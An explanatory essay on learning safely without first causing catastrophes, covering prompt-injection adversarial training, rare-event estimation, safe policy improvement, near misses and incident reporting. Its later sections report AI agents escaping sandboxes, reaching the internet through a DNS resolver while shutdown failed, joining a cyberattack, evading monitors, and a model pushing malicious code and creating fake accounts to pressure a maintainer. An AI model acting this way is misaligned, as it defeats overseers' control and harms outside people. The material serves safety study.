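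OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a set of defending models at the same time. In each game, GPT-Red could alter one thing the defender would read, and it earned a reward if the defender followed the instruction planted there. The defender earned a reward for resisting and completing its original task. The training used about as much computing power as a large reinforcement-learning run on one of OpenAI's main models. In smaller controlled experiments, defenders that faced a learning adversary became more robust than those that faced a fixed one.

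The adversary often settled on a narrow set of attacks when it faced only one defender model. Facing several taught it to look for each model's particular weaknesses, and an attack that worked on one model often failed on another.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks as training data for its model GPT-5.6. To find out whether the lessons carried over, Wallace and colleagues kept several kinds of attack out of that training:

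| What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks (it had trained only on the weaker half), unfamiliar sets of tasks, and the whole field of agentic coding | It resisted more than 50% in each test and up to 89% in the best one |
| A fresh exercise in which GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to the model | Fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Attacks that people had written in a 2025 competition | It resisted all of them |

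This is much stronger evidence than the story experiment, because robustness extended to harder attacks and to a field left out of training. But GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the tests, so a different adversary might succeed more often. The people who wrote the human attacks had not been trying to defeat GPT-5.6. Even if each attack is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one does grows as an attacker keeps trying. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

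The tests also covered only one type of failure, in which the model obeys an instruction that somebody has planted. They don't show whether this training would stop an agent from deleting a colleague's files by mistake. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that training against one method of finding attacks generally gives weak protection against other methods.

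*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a trained adversary improved even at goals that were not in its training. A person could therefore name a new kind of failure and soon have examples of it, without training another adversary. But someone still has to name the failure and provide a way to recognise when an attack has caused it.

### Failures that no search finds

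*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the remaining gap: a model can perform well in training and still behave unacceptably on some input after deployment. Users may try things that the adversary never considered, and attackers may search with more resources than the developer had. (A model might also behave well only when it suspects a test.)

As an extreme case, suppose a model does harm only when the SHA-256 hash of its input equals one particular value. SHA-256 turns any text into one of 2^256 random-looking numbers, so no computer could find a harmful input by searching. Yet it is easy to estimate that a random input has about a one in 2^256 chance of being harmful. Wu and Hilton use a similar case to show that estimating the probability of an event can be much easier than finding an example of it.

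The Alignment Research Center proposes to use this difference by analysing the inside of the network to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, without needing an input that causes one. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be strongly active at once, and each is strongly active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, so no practical test would include such an input.

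This estimate depends on the features being independent. If the 20 features always occur together, the true probability is one in 100. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no value in one layer and compares it with the same value in the next. The two always match, but a method that models one layer at a time misses that they are connected and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

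The estimate also depends on which inputs count as likely. The hash example is reassuring if inputs are random, but a person who planted the trigger would know which text to send. The method still needs a judge that can recognise the catastrophe.

With a good estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, a developer could adjust the network to lower it, much as ordinary training lowers the average error. If the estimate comes from a search for examples, this is essentially adversarial training. Training on an estimate derived from the network's internal workings could, in principle, reduce failures that no search has found.

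So far, researchers have tested such estimates only on small networks. Wu and Hilton used language models with one to four layers and estimated how often random text would make a model produce a particular word or word fragment. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs and found them to be between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They gave each method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs, so random sampling would almost always have found nothing. The methods that searched for examples gave the best estimates, while those that extrapolated from the models' internal activity were less accurate but still more accurate than random sampling.

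For the rarest outputs, searches often find no example and return an estimate of zero, which is dangerous if the event is a catastrophe. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid many of these zeros by estimating the probability in stages inside the network. For example, nine stages that each have a one-in-ten chance multiply to one in a billion. If overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, their method usually does better than the best earlier method based on internal activity. If underestimates are much worse, the earlier method can do better because its estimates tend to be too high. A designer worried about catastrophes would probably choose the method that tends to overestimate.

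Wu, Lecomte and colleagues report the most promising result in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Their method calculates how a network's weights transform the whole range of possible inputs, without running any input through the network. It estimated probabilities of roughly one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. For events that rare, random sampling was less accurate than always guessing a probability of zero.

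They point out that training on a calculated probability could teach a model to avoid an event that has never occurred, even in simulation. Like a good world model, this would be an exception to the rule about untried actions, although the designer would still need an exact description of the event and of the possible inputs. However, the accuracy guarantees apply to wide, untrained networks with random weights. Any network that is deployed will have been trained, and training gives the weights a structure that the method doesn't yet account for.

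## Starting from a policy that is already safe

The company's old delivery robot is slow, but it follows a painted line that stays two metres from the stairwell, and it has never fallen. A new robot that starts by copying it should not fall either. It needs no penalty to learn this, because the person who painted the line knew about the stairs. Researchers call an existing policy like this a baseline. A baseline can be a program that is always running, whereas a mentor has to be available when the agent asks.

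The old robot's records contain thousands of trips two metres from the stairs and none at one metre. They would look the same if the stairs were replaced by a wall and the floor were safe right up to it. Records without disasters therefore show one safe route but not where danger begins, so anyone who wants a faster robot has to decide how far it may depart from that route.

### Testing a new policy on old records

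*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposes a test that a new policy must pass before anyone runs it. The designer chooses a minimum average return, usually the old policy's, and an acceptable error rate, such as 5%.

1. The algorithm puts four-fifths of the recorded trips aside.
2. It uses the remaining fifth to choose one candidate policy.
3. It uses the trips it put aside to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's average return, with 95% confidence.
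4. If the bound reaches the minimum, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the company keeps the old policy.

Step 3 uses the same weighting as the simulator with too many pedestrians. If the old robot turned left at a junction on 20% of trips and the candidate would turn left on 80%, each recorded left turn counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times. The weights multiply along a trip, so a sequence of five such turns counts 4^5 = 1,024 times.

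The algorithm tests only one candidate because bad policies sometimes pass by luck, and each extra candidate would be another chance for that to happen. Repeating the whole procedure also raises the chance of accepting a bad policy. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original bound. Over k rounds, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy is at most k times the error rate for a single round. With a 5% error rate, this bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so gives no guarantee.

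The strictest version of the test found an improved policy using 900 recorded runs of Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Versions that rely on statistical approximations needed as few as 50. The test wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of the Mountain Car trials, and in none of the trials on a small grid or on an advertising problem built from a real company's data.

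To be cautious about untried actions, the test rescales returns so that the worst possible one is 0, and it counts any trip the old policy could never have made as a 0. This works badly for the stairwell. If the scale includes returns as low as −1,000,000, a delivery worth 10 points is only about a hundred-thousandth of the range, and the company might need some ten billion recorded trips to detect the difference. If the designer leaves falls off the scale, a step into the stairwell counts the same as a failed delivery, so a candidate that fell on 1% of its trips could pass by doing better on the others.

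### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Multiplying weights along a trip can also make the data needed grow exponentially with the trip's length. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid this with a method called SPIBB, which counts how often the records contain each action in each state. If the count is below a chosen threshold, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. It can redistribute the remaining probability among the other actions.

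Suppose the records of one junction contain 500 left turns, 300 moves straight ahead and 2 right turns, and the threshold is 50.

| Move | Times recorded | Baseline probability | Estimated return | Ordinary learning | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 500 | 62.3% | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Straight | 300 | 37.5% | 8 | 0% | 99.8% |
| Right | 2 | 0.2% | 10 | 100% | 0.2% |

Ordinary learning produces a policy that always turns right, because both recorded trips with a right turn went well. But if a right turn led to a fall one time in ten, two such trips would both go well 81% of the time. SPIBB keeps the probability of the right turn at 0.2% and gives the remaining 99.8% to the better of the two well-tested moves. A variant may also lower the probability of a rare action, but never raise it. If the right turn had an estimated return of 3, the variant would reduce its probability to zero and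 always go straight.

Laroche and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid in which a quarter of moves go in the wrong direction. They generated 100,000 sets of records and looked at the worst 1% of the resulting policies. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced terrible policies, even from large sets of records, because some actions still appeared only once or twice. The variant has no proof of safety, but even its worst policies did better than the baseline. The version with a proof did slightly worse than the variant. When the baseline was close to random, SPIBB was too cautious on small sets of records and ordinary learning did better, so the method is most useful when the baseline is already good.

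The proof is little help in practice. Its formula requires a threshold in the millions to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a loss of at most 0.1 on that grid, but the experiments used thresholds of around 10 or 20.

Counts are also weak evidence about rare catastrophes. If going straight led to a fall one time in 1,000, the 300 recorded moves would have a 74% chance of including no falls. In that case, SPIBB would raise the use of that move from 37.5% to 99.8%, and falls from it would become 2.7 times as common. The method protects the robot from moves the baseline rarely made, but not from small risks in moves the baseline made often.

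SPIBB also needs the baseline's probabilities, which are unknown when the records come from human drivers. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar bounds when those probabilities are estimated from the records.

### Why imitation is not enough

The new robot could simply imitate the recorded trips. Suppose it copies each step with 99% accuracy, and a mistake puts it on a square the old robot never visited. The records don't show how to return from there. If it never recovers, it spends on average about 4 steps of a 30-step trip off the known route and about 15 steps of a 60-step trip, so doubling the length of the trip nearly quadruples the time off the route.

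A model of safe behaviour can also misjudge actions it has never seen. Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *SAFER*, studied a simulated robot arm that had to lift objects out of containers without touching the sides. An earlier method, PARROT, learns from good demonstrations which actions are likely and steers a new learner towards them. It turned out to rate many unsafe actions as likely. Over six new tasks of 50,000 steps each, agents using PARROT committed about 10,500 violations in total, compared with about 9,700 for agents that learned from scratch. (The agents that learned from scratch almost never completed a task, so they may have had fewer chances to go wrong near the container.)

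Slack and colleagues' own method also trains on labeled unsafe examples and learns to make those actions unlikely. It cut the total to about 2,800. They acknowledge that it may not work where no unsafe examples exist and nobody can simulate them, as is usually the case with catastrophes.

Even a perfect copy can become less cautious with further training. If the company then rewards the robot for speed, each update favours shorter routes, and the robot gets no penalty for passing closer to the stairs until it falls. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a language model. When the model was trained for helpfulness alone, its safety score dropped to about 0.9 below the minimum the researchers had set.

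### SOOPER: exploring with a safe policy in reserve

An agent can keep the baseline ready to take over instead of copying it once. Wendl and colleagues do this in their method SOOPER, where they call the baseline the safe prior. It comes from a simulator or recorded data, and it must keep the expected harm within the budget in every world the designer considers plausible.

The agent also learns a world model from its experience and uses it to estimate what would happen if it took one action and then handed control to the prior:

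Q_c(s,a) = expected sum of γ^k × (cost + λ × uncertainty) over the following steps

- k counts the steps from now, and γ discounts later ones.
- The cost is what the model predicts for each step.
- The uncertainty is the disagreement among several neural networks about the next state.
- λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts as if it were harm.

At step t, the agent takes its own action only if

cost so far + γ^t × Q_c(s,a) < d

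where d is the budget. Otherwise the prior acts.

Suppose the budget is 1, the robot has already used 0.3, and discounting is negligible. The robot proposes to drive a little closer to the stairs than usual. The model predicts a further cost of 0.2 if the prior takes over afterwards, and uncertainty adds 0.3. The total is 0.8, which is within the budget, so the robot goes ahead. If it then proposes to drive even closer, uncertainty adds 0.6 instead. The total would be 1.1, which is over the budget, so the prior steers the robot back to the line.

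The rule depends on whether the prior could still bring the robot back safely, so the robot may visit places that the prior would avoid, which lets it collect data from beyond the painted line.

The agent does most of its learning inside the world model, where unsafe behaviour harms nobody. An imagined episode ends where the prior would take over in reality, and the agent's final reward is a cautious estimate of what the prior would have earned from there. If that estimate is 4 points and another safe route earns 7, the agent learns the other route. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for needing rescue, because the lost reward already discourages it.

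The imagined rewards also include a bonus for uncertain actions, so the agent explores unfamiliar places as far as the switching rule allows. Each real trip reduces the model's uncertainty, which lowers the cost estimates, so the prior takes over less often. Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent stays within the budget in every episode, with high probability, while its average performance approaches that of the best safe policy.

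The proof assumes that:

- random disturbances are independent from step to step and follow a bell curve;
- the environment's behaviour, the rewards and the costs change gradually, at rates the designer knows;
- the environment is simple enough, in a precise mathematical sense, for limited data to generalise;
- the prior is safe in every plausible world, and the real world is one of them.

A stairwell fits the second assumption poorly, since the cost jumps at the edge. The practical version also departs from the theory because it relies on neural networks' estimates of their own uncertainty, which are unreliable. It learns the costs from data too, so presumably some costly events must appear in the simulator, the old records or the budgeted harm.

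In the main experiments, Wendl and colleagues trained a prior for each of five simulated tasks under altered physics, then continued training under the true physics. They compared SOOPER with three other methods that started from the same priors. Two of these were standard algorithms that learn to stay within a limit but don't guarantee it during training. Only SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, its rewards matched or exceeded those of any other method that stayed within the budget. This is good evidence that a safe start does not by itself keep later training safe. But each measurement was an average of 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget.

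SOOPER also stayed within the budget when its prior came from two million recorded steps of a navigation task, and when it had to swing up a pole using only camera images. The real race car that doubled its reward made 60 decisions per second, with delays in its steering and position measurements, and had to get past three tyres to reach its goal.

Wendl and colleagues list two problems for future work that matter a great deal for catastrophes: providing guarantees about particular states, such as the bottom of the stairs, instead of about total cost, and learning in a single run without resets.

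### When a learner can never leave its safe set

Every guarantee so far requires the agent to know a safe policy. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) show in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that if their agent knows a policy that satisfies every limit with room to spare, it can, with high probability, learn without a single violation, even if it has to estimate that policy's costs. If it knows only that such a policy exists, it must first search for one, and the violations during the search add up to a fixed total. A fixed total is acceptable for some harms, such as damage to the replaceable levers in the factory, but not for others.

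Even a known safe starting point may not be enough. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) considers a learner that must pick a safe action in every round. It starts with a set of actions it knows to be safe and a list of possible safety rules, one of which is true. After each action, it gets a noisy reading of how close that action came to the limit and discards the rules that don't fit the readings so far. It may take an action only if every remaining rule permits it.

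Suppose a robot's load wobbles in proportion to its speed, and the wobble must stay below 0.5. Speeds up to 0.5 metres per second are already known to be safe. The robot drives at 0.5 metres per second and measures a wobble of 0.1. The wobble is therefore 0.2 times the speed, so the robot can infer from this safe trial that any speed below 2.5 metres per second is also safe, which is five times the fastest speed it has tried.

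If standing still is the only action the robot knows to be safe, its wobble is zero whatever the true rule is. That reading eliminates none of the possible rules, so the robot must stand still forever.

Sridharan and Yoo prove a general version. Suppose that even if the learner had perfect readings for every action in the safe set, each action outside it would still be forbidden by at least one rule consistent with those readings. If the best action in the set is worse than the best truly safe action by c points, a learner that must always be safe loses at least c points per round. This follows almost immediately because the learner may take only actions it can show to be safe, and nothing it can observe will ever let it add an action to the set.

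The unopened door is such a case, because nothing in the corridor shows what is behind it. If the goods lift would earn an extra 10 points per trip, a robot that must always be safe gives up 10,000 points over 1,000 trips.

The difficulty comes from requiring safety in every round. Sridharan and Yoo show that if violations only have to be small on average, the learner can try any action that at least one remaining rule permits and learn from its mistakes, so it needs no link between safe and untried actions. When a violation would be catastrophic, the designer has to supply that link, for instance by giving the robot a sensor whose reading changes before it reaches the edge.

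### Staying safe while learning from human feedback

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more common. Training for helpfulness can make answers more harmful, so some methods add a minimum score for harmlessness. These methods usually aim for the model to meet the minimum by the end of training, and it may fall below that score along the way.

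Chen and colleagues' method, ZO-LBPG, is designed to keep every version of the model above the minimum, including the slightly altered copies it tries out to find a direction for improvement. It has to start from a model that already meets the minimum with some margin. It then maximizes

helpfulness + η × log(margin)

The margin is the model's average harmlessness score minus the minimum, and η (eta) is a small constant. As the margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and the pull back towards safety grows stronger. If η is 0.1, the pull has a strength of 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 10 at a margin of 0.01. The method estimates the margin from yes-or-no safety judgments and uses the low end of the estimate. It also limits each update so that no margin can shrink by more than half.

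They compared it with ZPGPD-HF, which meets the minimum only on average over training. The comparison used a language model with about 3 billion parameters and a starting helpfulness score of 2.39.

| | ZO-LBPG | ZPGPD-HF |
|---|---|---|
| Final helpfulness | 2.74 | 2.94 |
| Versions below the harmlessness minimum | None | 43.5% |
| Smallest margin | +0.025 | −0.51 |

The versions from ZPGPD-HF that met the minimum had an average helpfulness of 2.86, still higher than ZO-LBPG's. A developer who keeps the model in a laboratory could therefore allow violations, discard the unsafe versions and end up with a more helpful model. ZO-LBPG's extra caution is worthwhile when unsafe versions can do harm during training, for example because they already talk to customers.

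This was also a very small test of the method. Chen and colleagues adjusted only eight parameters and simulated the human judgments using scores from other models. At their settings, a full run of 300 updates takes about 157 million such judgments, far more than any company could collect from people. Their bound on the number of judgments includes a term that grows 32-fold each time the number of trained parameters doubles.

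The guarantee covers the average harmlessness of the model's answers. A model could stay above the minimum at every step of training and still give one person instructions that lead to a disaster.

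## Learning from near misses and warning signs

The delivery robot now drives towards the stairwell on the wet floor and starts braking one metre from the edge. A delivery earns 10 points plus 3 points for each metre per second of speed, so the robot keeps trying to go faster. At 1.9 metres per second, it stops 8 centimetres from the edge. This is a near miss, an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not.

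If the designer penalizes only falls, the near miss is the robot's highest-scoring trip so far. The designer could also subtract 10 × (1 − d) points, where d is the robot's distance from the edge, in metres, when it stops.

| Speed (metres per second) | Distance left | Return, penalty for falls only | Return, graded penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.63 m | 13.6 | 9.9 |
| 1.6 | 0.35 m | 14.8 | 8.3 |
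| 1.9 | 0.08 m | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 2.0 | Falls | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |

With a penalty for falls only, returns rise with speed right up to the point where the robot falls. A neural network that extended this trend would predict about 16 points at 2 metres per second, where the robot would in fact fall. With the graded penalty, returns drop as the robot approaches that speed, so the same network would steer it back towards lower speeds before any fall. A robot with a separate table entry for each speed can't extend a trend, but the graded penalty would still lead it to settle on 1.2 metres per second instead of 1.9, where a slightly wetter patch of floor would make it fall.

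Time to collision, the distance divided by the speed of approach, is often a better measure of danger for a moving robot than distance. A robot half a metre from the edge has two seconds left if it is approaching at 0.25 metres per second, but half a second at 1 metre per second.

### Two sources of warning signs

The designer already knows that stairs are dangerous, so they can use this kind of warning sign to write the distance penalty before the robot has ever moved, without needing a catastrophe first.

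An algorithm can also learn warning signs from the states that came before past catastrophes. Intrinsic fear, for example, marks the last few states before each catastrophe as dangerous. This could reveal signs that no designer had thought of, such as a wheel that vibrates shortly before it slips, but only after the first catastrophe has happened.

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that had almost no advance knowledge of danger and received a signal of 1 when it failed catastrophically and 0 otherwise. They state that an agent learning only from such a signal must fail a few times, so zero failures in training is "impossible".

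Their method trains a second network, the safety critic, to estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure. Training raises the estimate for actions the current policy favours and lowers it for actions already in the agent's records, so unfamiliar actions look more dangerous. Before each move, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks whether the estimate is below a threshold. If it isn't, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. If no draw passes, it takes the action with the lowest estimate.

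In five simulated tasks, including a walking robot and an arm that pushed a block without toppling it, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. The paper plots the failure counts but doesn't list them. Even when the permitted failure probability was zero, the agents had "quite a few failures" because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The failure rate dropped below the permitted level after about 500 episodes.

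Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that, if the permitted probability shrinks at the right rate, total failures grow at most in proportion to the square root of training time. Training for 100 times as long would raise this limit tenfold. This guarantee is much weaker than the fixed total for the agent that crosses off damaging machines.

Two further experiments gave the agent some warning. A simulated car had to cross a maze with traps. It began each episode with 25 health points, lost one for every step inside a trap, and failed when it had none left. With the original signal, the car could spend 24 steps in traps and escape without receiving any warning. In the first experiment, it received a penalty for every step in a trap. The method again had fewer failures than its competitors, though Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that this is an easier problem.

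In the second experiment, the researchers kept the original signal but started the agent with 1,000 recorded transitions, labeled by hand as unsafe if the car was inside a trap. All the methods then failed less often, especially the safety critic. One step in a trap is not a failure, so the agent could learn from the labels what a person already knew, that traps eventually lead to failure. This is a practical way to supply a warning sign if somebody can identify the traps and get recordings from inside them without losing a car.

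### Learning from recoveries

Later methods have reduced violations further, often by starting with more knowledge. SOOPER, for example, stayed within its harm budget throughout training, but it had to start from a safe policy.

Hsu, Huang and Ha (2021), in *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning*, let agents learn from near misses. The designer defines a danger scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (failed), based for example on the distance to the nearest obstacle or how far an object has tilted, and anything from 0.5 upwards counts as danger. Whenever an action brings the agent back below 0.5, the algorithm stores it as a recovery. When the agent later gets into similar danger, it repeats a stored recovery. The agent uses the scale to detect danger but doesn't try to minimise it, so it has no reason to avoid every slightly risky place.

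They compared this with a version of intrinsic fear. The table shows each method's failures during training as a fraction of the worst method's failures on the same task, so the worst method scores 1.

| Task | Looking back from failures | Danger scale set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among fixed hazards | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Push a box among fixed hazards | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Survive among moving obstacles | 0.70 | 0.12 |
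| Push a block without toppling it | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Turn a pen in a robot hand without dropping it | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Handle an egg without crushing it | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Looking back at the steps before a failure worked better when the hazards stayed still, perhaps because those steps are then similar from one failure to the next. Moving obstacles can lead to collisions in many different ways. The comparison is confounded because the two methods also used different learning algorithms, and the results on the right combine the stored recoveries with an adaptive penalty for danger.

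Neither approach eliminated failures. When Hsu and colleagues tried different settings for grouping similar situations, their own method's failure rate ranged from 43% to 56% on the first task and from 5% to 11% on the block task. The algorithm can store a recovery only after it has happened once, so the agent's first escape from each kind of danger depends on its ordinary policy or luck.

### How people respond to near misses

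Organisations face the same shortage of data as the robot, since an airline can't wait for a hundred crashes before it changes its procedures. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), the organisation theorists James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz describe how an organisation can compensate by studying its few disasters in much greater detail and by treating events that nearly happened as additional experience. They also point out that a near collision is ambiguous, because it shows both that the danger was real and that the existing safeguards were enough to avoid it.

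Aviation has a system for collecting reports of such events. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. Pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes to it in confidence, with some protection from punishment if the mistake was unintentional.

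Collecting reports is not enough if people draw the wrong lesson. In Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants judged the manager of a space mission that had escaped disaster by luck about as favourably as one whose mission had succeeded, and more favourably than one whose mission had failed after the same decisions. In another experiment, participants deciding whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather were more willing to take the risk if they knew that earlier rovers had come through similar weather unharmed.

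The robot penalised only for falling makes a similar error when it treats a stop 8 centimetres from the edge as its best trip. Surviving can be evidence of safety when nobody knows the odds, but one escape is very weak evidence. Plaut and colleagues accept that an agent may sometimes detect a close call, but it still can't tell how likely a catastrophe was. Somebody therefore has to decide how bad a near miss was, and Dillon and Tinsley's results suggest that people tend to be too lenient.

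### When a near miss can stand in for a catastrophe

A near miss can teach an agent or an organisation how to avoid a catastrophe only if both have the same causes. For the robot,

P(fall) = P(slip near the edge) × P(fall, given a slip) + P(fall without a slip)

Suppose the robot slips near the edge on one trip in 1,000, and one slip in 100 ends in a fall, so slips cause one fall per 100,000 trips. An error in the robot's map also sends it through an open fire door and down the second stairwell on two trips per 100,000. If the designer eliminates every slip, falls drop by only a third, from three to two per 100,000 trips, but the robot looks perfectly safe because it no longer has any near misses.

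The two flights to Dulles meet the condition. Both crews made the same mistake in the same place, and the outcomes differed because of little more than luck. Any change that stopped crews from descending too early would have prevented both the near miss and the crash.

The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, shows the danger of monitoring the wrong events. Managers had taken a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe. But such injuries mostly come from things like trips, falls and careless use of tools. Handrails and safety boots help prevent them, but would not have stopped operators from overfilling a tower with flammable liquid during a start-up, which led to the explosion. Earlier releases of flammable vapour from the same unit were much more relevant near misses, and the company had not acted on them adequately.

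### Sandbox escapes at OpenAI

AI developers now have warning signs of their own. In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of the sandbox in which the company was testing them, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The incident did real damage, so it was more than a near miss, but it was far from the worst that an escaped system might do. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

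OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and described its repairs in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It strengthened the sandboxes and separated risky work from the internet, so that breaking through one barrier would not be enough to get out. Its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, so it extended monitoring to all tool-using training and testing of its more capable models. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to either confirm it was a false alarm or pause the work.

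On September 20, a model got out again while OpenAI was testing it on a search task without internet access. It could still reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and it used this service to send questions to a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. The breach revealed a weakness in the shutdown system that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

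OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. In October it announced that these models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It published a fuller account in November, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The main changes, as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, are:

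- If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
- A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and also stops the most capable research models if the control system itself goes down.
- Teams of OpenAI's own models keep trying to break out, so that the company can find gaps before a training run does.
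- A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before release.

These changes pass the shared-causes test for one important class of accident. A model that attacked a hospital from inside the sandbox might use the same kind of configuration error and benefit from the same slow shutdown, so repairing both makes that attack less likely too. But each repair removes only known causes. The August repairs did not close the DNS route, and OpenAI doesn't claim its new sandboxes are impossible to escape.

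Some dangers are missing from past incident records because their causes are new. OpenAI reported in July that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a barrier in a sandbox, whereas a newer, more persistent model often kept looking for a way around it. Years of incident reports about the earlier models would have given little warning of this. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, but acknowledges that the new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

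A model can also be dangerous without escaping its sandbox. After OpenAI's tests, employees can use a model with access to the internet and company systems. A stronger sandbox wouldn't stop the model from misusing access it was deliberately given. Sandbox escapes and such misuse may share one cause, a model's willingness to exceed its instructions, but escapes are weak evidence of what the model would do with legitimate access.

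Developers also can't learn from incidents that nobody notices. Kahn reports that OpenAI acknowledged dozens more incidents only after the Hugging Face attack became public, and that an outside research firm, Transluce, found signs of a possible attempt to hack a cryptocurrency exchange around the time of the September escape. A model that could reliably evade the monitors would leave no near misses to study. Training against the detected escapes could make this worse by teaching the model to escape undetected, just as the Road Runner agent learned to die where its blocker couldn't see the danger.

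Companies may also be reluctant to disclose the near misses they notice. Pilots who report their mistakes get some protection, but California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 escapes from its testing environments, according to EconoTimes. The state is seeking a court order requiring safeguards, which may well be justified. However, other developers could conclude that detailed incident records are a legal risk, which would leave the whole industry with fewer near misses to learn from.

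## Language-model agents trained in mock environments

Unlike the delivery robot, whose table starts full of zeros, a language-model agent starts with a lot of information about what can go wrong. Before anyone penalises it, it learns during pretraining to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which includes accident reports, safety manuals and accounts by engineers who deleted the wrong database. Even if the model has never deleted anything, it can usually answer correctly when a user asks what a certain delete command would do to a company's customer records.

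A language-model agent carries a lot over from similar cases, including ones it has only read about, so one condition of the argument about untried actions fails. A penalty still has no effect until something triggers it, but the agent may not treat an untried catastrophe like any other untried action.

However, pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, and people write about both careful and careless engineers, so the model can continue text about either kind. Later training largely determines which kind it acts like when it gets access to real tools.

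### Knowing that an action is harmful and avoiding it

An agent needs three things to avoid a harmful action in practice:

- Knowledge: if somebody describes the action and asks about it, the model answers that it is harmful.
- Disposition: the model avoids the action even when it is the quickest way to finish a task.
- Recognition: in the middle of an unfamiliar task, the model notices that its next step is an action of this kind.

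An agent can get much of the knowledge it needs from pretraining and still do harm. In a simulated clinic described in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026), a user asked an agent built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. The agent found an order for 1,000 milligrams twice a day, raised it to 1,500 and reported success. If asked, the model would probably have advised against guessing a dose, but here it had to notice that it was guessing.

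In July 2026, a much more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, caused a more serious incident during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

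In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so it knew about the harm but was not disposed to avoid it. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise, which looks more like a failure to recognise real targets. They found similar but less prominent problems in other developers' models.

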